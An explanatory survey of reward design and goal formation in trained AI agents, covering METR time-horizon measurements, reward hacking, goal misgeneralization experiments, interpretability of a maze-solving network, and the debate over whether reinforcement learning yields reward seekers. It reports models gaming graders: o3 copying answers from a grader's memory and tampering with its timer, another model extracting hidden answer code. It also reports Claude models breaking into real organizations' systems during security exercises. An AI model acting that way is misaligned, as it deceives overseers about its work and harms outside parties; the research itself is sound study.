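Software provides many tasks of this kind because computers can run and test code. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on how researchers reward such work. One task is to fix a reported bug in a large project. The agent has to find the cause and edit the right files so that the project's tests pass. It gets no reward for the search itself, just as the agent in the treasure world got none for fetching the key.

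Running a whole project's tests takes a lot of computation, so some developers use a reward that takes less, such as similarity to a known solution. Others also reward intermediate steps, because few early attempts pass every test. Masud and colleagues recommend keeping the tests as the main signal. They describe one method, Posterior-GRPO, that also rewards good reasoning, but only if the program passes its tests.

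*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks such agents can finish. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually much faster.

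In early 2026, METR researcher Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, about 12. In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would reach 40 hours in just under 11 months.

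Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

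Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a computer could check, which also makes tasks suitable for outcome rewards. The November update added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons for 80% success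 estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. An agent's horizon can therefore be much longer on tasks with a clear check than in ordinary work.

### Reward hacking

A grader that runs tests checks only what the tests cover. Suppose a program must sort any list, but the grader tries just three. One of the model's eight answers sorts correctly, another recognizes the three test lists and returns their stored solutions, and the other six fail. GRPO gives the real solution and the trick the same advantage, 1.73, and makes both more common. On harder problems, the trick may succeed more often than honest attempts, and then it spreads faster. *Reward hacking* means obtaining a high score by means the designers did not intend, and from the algorithm's point of view it is a strategy like any other. (Whether a model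 that does this wants reward is a question for a later section.)

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. By the same principle, a score may track quality well among ordinary answers but badly among answers that training has selected for their scores. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's quality and the grader's error, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points above average in quality, and the other two points are error. If the grader greatly overrates a few answers, those answers will dominate the top scores.

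Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to imitate its scores. They then selected answers that an imitation scored highly. The imitation's scores kept rising, while the large network's first rose and then fell, roughly as

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures the distance from the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the imitation. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, true quality peaks at d = 5 and is back at its starting level at d = 10. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the curve had log d in place of the second d.

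How often models hack depends heavily on the task. METR's June 2025 report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* found that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR thought the difference arose because o3 could see the whole scoring function in the second set. In one of those tasks, o3 had to write a faster program. It instead found the correct answer in the grader's memory, returned it, and tampered with how the grader measured time. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour fitted the user's intentions, the model answered no all ten times.

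A year later, the problem was serious enough to spoil a measurement. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR gave no percentage, and it noted that the rate can depend on the wording of the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such runs:

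| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

### Hacking in a small world

Commercial language models are too expensive to retrain for experiments, and outsiders don't know exactly which rewards shaped them. Çağatan and Zhao therefore returned to the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017. Several of these worlds have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers intended. Çağatan and Zhao converted the worlds to text and used GRPO to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward.

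In a world called Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit, but its observed reward comes from crossing arrows in the right direction. Before training, the models scored badly on both the observed and hidden rewards. During training, they learned to step on and off a single arrow, much as an agent in the treasure world might pick up and drop the key. In the two largest models, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near 0, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

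Another world has a short route across a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden reward, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, a narrower gap than in smaller models. In a third world, which has no hidden reward, most of the models learned to walk into water. Each step reduced the reward by one point and entering water ended the episode, so dying early scored better than searching for a long time without finding the goal.

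Çağatan and Zhao tried four ways to prevent the shortcut in the supervisor world. They switched to GiGPO, a version of GRPO that gives credit to individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same state. They also told the model to explore, let it see ten past steps instead of two, and rewarded it for varying its choice of tokens. None of these worked, although telling the model to explore delayed the shortcut. They attribute the failures to the model's competence, since even an untrained model can read the map and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a shortcut before it has tried the safe route.

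That explanation is less convincing for Boat Race. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the task, but its observed reward was only 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models got from stepping back and forth. Even if the trained models had tried complete laps, such a small difference in reward would have done little to reinforce the change. Better exploration can find a strategy with a higher reward, but it can't correct a reward function that gives about the same reward to two strategies when the designers want only one.

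### When a wrong reward does no harm

Rewards need not be perfect, however. Shang and colleagues divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones, by how they affect the true reward during training. One benign error is giving a bad answer a reward that is wrong but still below the model's average reward. Training usually still makes that answer rarer.

An error also does little damage if the model almost never produces the affected answer. Shang and colleagues prove this even for an idealized algorithm that takes every possible answer into account. But for their guarantee to hold over a longer training run, the answer must be rarer at the start, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with the length of the run. A trick that is harmless in a short experiment could therefore still come to dominate the model's answers if training continues for long enough.

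Surprisingly, an error can help. Suppose a model gives a poor answer with probability 69%, a mediocre one with probability 30%, and the best one with probability 1%, and these earn rewards of 0, 0.5, and 1. The average reward is 0.16. If the answers share no features, each answer's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The rate is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084 for the best, so the mediocre answer's score grows about 12 times as fast. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then get stuck near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

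If the grader wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.01 and only the best answer has a positive advantage. The error therefore keeps training from reinforcing the mediocre answer. For the same reason, partial credit can backfire if the model is much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. Designers add intermediate rewards to help a model that rarely succeeds, but these rewards can also lead such a model to learn a mediocre strategy instead of a good one.

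The proofs cover a simple policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models by giving more weight to the reward errors that are harmful according to their theory. This weighting usually predicted a model's performance after training better than counting all errors equally, but the predictions were still sometimes weak.

### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

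An agent can also pursue its assigned task while ignoring limits its designers took for granted. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open.

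In July, Anthropic reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning. To test the explanation, its researchers restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Given clearer signs that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

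Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, continuing to try to solve the task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the exercise, coordinating with other agents or trying to hide what they had done. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

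Outcome rewards could encourage recklessness, since a grader that checks only for success gives a reckless solution the same score as a careful one, but Anthropic's evidence is mixed. It found biased reasoning in some records of reinforcement learning, but the behaviour did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. Adding training tasks aimed at good conduct reduced the behaviour. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

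## Which goal does a trained agent end up with, and where is it in the network?

Even if the grader never made a mistake, the rewards would not determine which goal an agent learns. When the treasure was always in the north-east corner, for example, an agent that sought the treasure would have earned the same rewards as one that sought the corner. Which of the two goals an agent learns must therefore depend on something else, such as the network's architecture, its random starting weights or how easy each goal is to learn.

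### When the rewards are right but not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version of this point. Suppose two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some new situation every policy that is optimal for the second does badly on the first. An agent that is competent at the second objective everywhere will then behave optimally for the first throughout training. If we know only that a training method produces a capable agent that does well on the first objective in training, the method may produce this agent, which will do badly on the first objective in the new situation. The proof shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is.

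Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example that needs only arithmetic. An assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight a score,

score = a × price + b × stops + c × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it books the flight with the highest score. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2.

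| Flight | Score with the customer's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Past choice* | | |
| Non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| *New choice* | | |
| Non-stop, day, price 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights favor the flight the customer chose in the past, because avoiding a stop outweighed everything else. In the new choice, neither flight has a stop, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

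*Goal misgeneralization* is the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from a badly written reward. The agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key earns more reward than one that opens the door, so its designers have to change the reward function. An agent that walks to an empty corner earns nothing, as it should, and the problem is that training never included an empty corner.

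Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence, as Shah and colleagues show with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. During training, the agent often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another and scoring far lower than an agent moving at random. It could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop.

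### Coins, keys and redundant questions

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

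An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often their agent would miss an invisible coin. The agent missed the visible coin slightly less often than that, so the coin may have attracted it weakly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

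When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably in the tests, and larger shares helped further. In the replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. In a variant that illustrates the second kind, the agent learned to pursue keys, though it earned reward only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The tests reversed this ratio, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that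 showed what it was carrying.

The choice between two candidate goals can also be arbitrary. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The reward did not favour colour over shape, and a designer could have wanted either.

The same failure can occur without a game or a reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each, the computer asked the user for the values of two unknown variables, then evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3. Gopher correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user responded. The examples fit both the rule "ask for whatever you need" and the rule "ask at least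 one question, then answer".

Experimenters designed most of these cases to produce the failure, so the cases are weak evidence of how common it is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 new environments, to find out whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will do there.

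### Training on the worst case

If a few unusual training levels can correct the goal, designers could add more, but they have to know which ones. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to find them automatically.

Training levels that separate the two goals may not be enough to produce the right one if they are rare. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, ignoring discounting, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average, while one that always finds the cheese scores 1. Training never reaches a perfect optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may stop at the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, that mouse scores 0. In general, ordinary training can produce the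 wrong goal whenever the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the gap from the best score at which training may stop.

Their alternative relies on *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret across levels is smallest. In effect, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps picking levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

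The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training brings worst-case regret to within ε of 0, the agent's regret is at most ε in each level, however rare the level was in training. This guarantees that its average regret after training is also at most ε, whatever mix of those levels it meets.

An adversary that only looked for low scores would not provide the same protection. If the cheese were walled off in some levels, every mouse would score 0 there, and the adversary could keep choosing those levels forever without teaching the mouse anything. Regret on those levels would also be 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not choose them.

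In practice, the adversary has to find the useful levels and estimate the regret in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods in three small worlds. One method stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. The other, ACCEL, also makes random changes to stored levels to produce similar ones. Both methods estimate regret by comparing the agent's current score on a level with its best score there so far. The researchers also tried using the exact regret, which they could calculate because the worlds were small.

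In two of the worlds, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. In the world with the cheese in the corner, ordinary training failed at 1%, but every regret-based method succeeded. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Estimated regret was less reliable. In a version of the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. An untrained agent rarely opens many chests on levels where chests are scarce, so its best score so far was far below what was possible. The estimate therefore understated how much the agent could still learn from these levels, and the adversary chose others.

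The theory also assumes that the adversary can produce levels in which the goals earn different rewards, and that the reward is correct in those levels. When no training level separated the goals in this way, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create one that did. The method finds such levels and makes sure the agent trains on them, but only if the designers' simulator can produce them, so it doesn't remove the identification problem.

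### The cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to find cheese in mazes, and one of these networks has become a test case for locating a goal inside an agent. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates what determines where the agent goes.

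In a sample of about 5,000 mazes where the route to the cheese branches off from the route to the corner, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would therefore be right equally often. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the branching point to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was short.

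An agent looking for the quickest route would count steps and ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese, because a wall may be in the way. Mini and colleagues therefore suggest that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance reduced the model's accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of 13 networks trained with different cheese areas, the effect of this distance was zero or reversed. Accuracy fell more, to 75.9%, when the distance from the cheese to the corner was left out.

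The researchers then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In 11 of the channels, the positive activations appeared at the position of the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the replacement should change the agent's moves only when the cheese is in a different place in the two mazes. Across 200 mazes, the agent's most likely move at the branching point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore carry the position of the cheese to the rest of the network, along with something else that affects the agent's moves.

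A broader measure gives a less clear result. The researchers averaged the change in the agent's move probabilities over all the open squares in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese is in a different place. But 0.88 of the 1.26 points appear even when the cheese hasn't moved. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, but point out that an average over whole mazes can hide large changes at a few important squares.

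The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation. When they set one cheese channel's activation for some square to a high value, the agent often walked towards that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner and often failed for squares far from it. The researchers measured success as the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the direct path to the chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.647 per step, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1% of the time. Real cheese on the chosen square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

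In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference, a "cheese vector", from the activations while the agent was running. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar "corner vector" by comparing a maze with a version whose open path reached further into the top-right corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to go to that corner. Applying both changes at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

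Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. This suggests that the channels encode where the cheese is. They represent a goal in the sense that they stand for an outcome and steer the agent towards it. But the network's tendency to approach cheese, and to prefer it to the corner in some mazes, must depend on other weights that nobody has yet identified.

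### Reading a language model's map

A corner-seeking agent would fail if someone rotated its maze. Arghal and colleagues applied this kind of test to the maze-walking language model described in the first section, which gets its goal from the prompt. They rotated, reflected and transposed 300 mazes, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the model's performance. It did worse in harder mazes, where its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in the densest mazes. Apart from its pull towards useless keys, the model seems to head for the marked goal wherever it is, but it often makes suboptimal moves.

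The model might make some of these wrong moves because it represents the maze inaccurately. The probes placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but recovered the walls less accurately. Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

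This conclusion needs some caution. The figure was 88% on grids with few walls, where two moves are often equally good, and 37% in the densest mazes, where only one move is best, so some of the matches on open grids may be luck. At every grid size, the model's moves were also optimal more often in the real maze than on the decoded map, so the model must have had information about the maze that the probe missed.

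The model reasons in text before it moves, and this changes what probes can decode. Their accuracy on the contents of the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, while a decoder's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66%. The decoder became less accurate on longer plans, however. Before reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing, and it did worse after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the maze towards the choice of the next move. A probe applied at only one moment could therefore miss the goal.

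### One goal, several, or a useful description

Researchers could interpret these findings in three ways. If the agent stores a single goal, finding it would tell us what the agent will try to do in a new situation. If different situations trigger different goals, we would also need to know the triggers to predict its behaviour. If the goal exists only in the observer's description, the network contains no goal to find, and only further tests of behaviour can improve the description.

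Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expect advanced agents to have goals inside them. By this they mean that an agent consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They argue that planning towards such outcomes is an efficient way to use limited data, so training will increasingly produce it. They also expect the goals to apply far beyond the training tasks. As evidence, they cite an early OpenAI model, InstructGPT, which learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a set of English responses. But their definition allows an agent to have several goals, and they describe it as an open question how far existing model-free agents plan towards goals inside the network. (The plan channels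 in the Sokoban network are later evidence that some do.)

When Langosco and colleagues let the coin agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. A single stored goal could explain this, but so could a simple habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles, which requires no stored outcome. The part of the network that estimates value, which training uses to judge the agent's actions, gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, even though the part that chooses actions moved the agent past it. The coin made no clear difference to the value estimates. If the network had a single goal, the estimates should have been highest where the agent was heading.

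The maze network gives the best evidence that a trained agent can have several goals. Whether it heads for the cheese or the corner depends on the maze's layout, and the researchers could weaken its pull toward the cheese and strengthen its pull toward the corner at the same time. Mini and colleagues conclude that trained policies in general may be best understood as pursuing several goals that depend on context.

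The agent's choices alone don't establish this, because one goal with two parts could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an agent values the cheese at 10 and the corner at 8, with γ = 0.9. It would go to the corner whenever the cheese was at least three steps farther away than the corner, so distances would predict its choices well. The separate edits to the network fit two mechanisms better, but they would also work on an agent that added up two values. The clearest sign of a trigger would be a choice that depends on something that doesn't affect the value of either outcome. Straight-line distance doesn't affect either value, but its effect on the agent's choices was small and inconsistent.

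Shah and colleagues trained an agent in another small world that also ended up with a mixed goal. It earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it, and shields protected it from them. Training episodes lasted only 25 steps, so monsters were nearly always present. In longer tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more apples than before, but fewer than an agent trained on long episodes. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters".

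By Shah and colleagues' definition, an agent has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there can be described as performing some task well. The agent doesn't have to represent the goal, and several descriptions may fit. Gopher's goal of asking at least one question is such a description, since nobody has looked for it inside the network. The coin agent's goal depended on the available tests. Until the experimenters made the wall passable, "go to the wall" fit its behaviour just as well as "go right".

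We can still compare how well a goal and other explanations fit an agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues did this for paths through a grid. They compared an agent that heads for some square, with occasional random moves, to one that follows a fixed rule based only on the square in front of it. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, the goal-directed agent was millions of times as likely as the fixed-rule agent to produce the observed moves. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the fixed rule fit slightly better. But the researchers constructed these paths by hand, and the calculation becomes impractical in large environments.

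The edits to the maze network are hard to explain if its goals are only descriptions of its behavior. Changing one activation can send the agent to a different part of the maze, so something in the network must connect that activation to where the agent goes. This argument is stronger for the cheese than for the corner, because some channels track the cheese's location, whereas the agent may reach the corner through a general tendency to move up and right that is spread across many weights. The cheese goal may therefore have an identifiable representation in the network, while the corner goal may be mostly a summary of the agent's habits.

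The evidence from the language model is inconclusive. As the first section described, the model's move changed only when Arghal and colleagues replaced the activations in every layer at once. In a control where the original and replacement activations supported the same move, the model made that move in all 144 attempts, so the replacement hadn't simply damaged the model. But replacing every layer can't separate the goal from the other information the activations carry, such as the positions of the walls and the agent, and the model's next move.

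## Does training on reward produce agents that seek reward?

The agents in the previous section learned to pursue corners, keys and cheese, which were correlated with reward during training. An agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself. Varying the training levels would not correct such an agent, because it would work out what each new level rewarded and do that. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether ordinary training produces such agents.

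### Reward as a cause of learning

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that the word "reward" misleads people. In a policy-gradient algorithm, reward is a number that controls how the weights change, but the word suggests something pleasant that an agent would naturally want. Turner's alternative term is "cognition-updater". He defined a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argued that training will not usually produce agents whose main aim is reward.

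One of Turner's examples is a person who presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. While the robot tidies up, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens the computations that recognize rubbish and steer the robot towards it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would change its network, but nothing in its training has made it want that change. If the room had blue walls, every success would also have happened near a blue wall, and he sees no more reason to expect the robot to seek reward than to seek blue walls.

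Suppose the treasure world has a lever one step from the start that writes 100 into the reward signal and ends the episode. REINFORCE learns only from actions the agent has taken, so an agent that never pulls the lever gets no update in favour of pulling it, however large the reward would be. A single accidental pull would produce such an update. For an agent that otherwise always takes the treasure, the baseline is 8.1, so the pull has an advantage of 91.9, about 30 times the advantage of 3.05 from which the agent learned to fetch the key.

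Turner advises keeping such buttons away from an agent until it can predict what pressing them would do to it. By then, an agent that cares about tidying would have a reason not to press one, since doing so would make it care less about tidying. He thinks most people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. He also rejects the idea that convergence theorems prove that training on reward produces agents that seek it. Watkins and Dayan's proof for Q-learning, for instance, requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

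The essay has limits that matter more now than they did in 2022. A note that Turner added in 2023 restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods. He also allowed that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, since such thoughts could help with all of them, and said he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. These last two points apply to today's leading language models, which are pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks.

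### Where the argument might fail

Some systems do use a score to make each choice. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers, a second network scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. AlphaZero's tree search chooses moves by their predicted effect on the result of the game. These systems are built to maximize an estimate of reward, but Turner's argument does not cover them. AlphaZero's search covers only moves on the board, so it cannot include tampering with the result.

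A stronger reply from critics is that a policy-gradient algorithm can train a network that itself optimizes reward. If a machine has two arms and one gives reward more often, a network with no inputs learns to pull that arm, and it keeps pulling it even if the arms swap after training. But if the network has a memory, sees the reward after each pull, and trains while the arms occasionally swap, it learns to change arms after a few failures. It still does this after training, when its weights no longer change.

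Probability theory determines how many failures the network should wait for before changing arms. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that the arms have just swapped. A failure is four times as likely if they have swapped, so each one multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After three failures the odds are (0.01/0.99) × 4³, or about 0.65 to 1. After four they are about 2.6 to 1, and the network should change arms. A network that learns this rule uses reward to decide what to do, although the algorithm that trained it only adjusted weights.

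This shows that such policies are possible, and suggests that they are likely only when the agent can observe its rewards and needs that information to do well. The sphere-collecting agent in the previous section could also observe its rewards, but it had learned to rely on its partner instead.

The remaining reply is that training selects for whatever earns a high score, and seeking the score is one way to earn it. Turner objects that, by the same reasoning, people would care above all about passing on their genes, because evolution selected them for doing so. Training also selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward, such as the corner that always held the treasure.

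That objection is strongest when there is only one task. Across thousands of different tasks, no single place or object always accompanies reward, but every task has a grader. Graders also make mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects the intended solution in 5% of tasks, an agent that always does what its designers want gets rewarded 95% of the time, while an agent that can predict the grader might get rewarded every time. Training would then favour the second agent, provided that its way of choosing actions arises at all.

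### Is reward hacking a counterexample?

By 2025, language models were gaming their graders often enough that many people thought Turner had been wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In *specification gaming*, the model finds an unintended way to earn a high score, such as writing the expected test answers into its program. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Almost all the known cases are specification gaming, which training would reinforce whether or not the model cared about reward. Turner pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave them the chance to edit their own reward function. The models edited it in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

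His critics doubt that the boundary is clear. When o3 tampered with the timer in METR's speed test, it could have been gaming the task or attacking the reward function, depending on whether the timer counts as part of that function. Others point out that models like o3 try tricks that training never rewarded, as long as the tricks fit the model's idea of solving the task. If that idea includes altering the tests, the model is pursuing something closer to the score than to what the user wanted, even if it would never overwrite the reward stored in the computer's memory. A deployed model usually has no stored reward to overwrite, so this difference may have little effect on what it does.

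Turner has also withdrawn his argument that an agent would learn what reward is only after acquiring other goals. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may think about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. It may also imitate the clever, reward-seeking AIs described in that text. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

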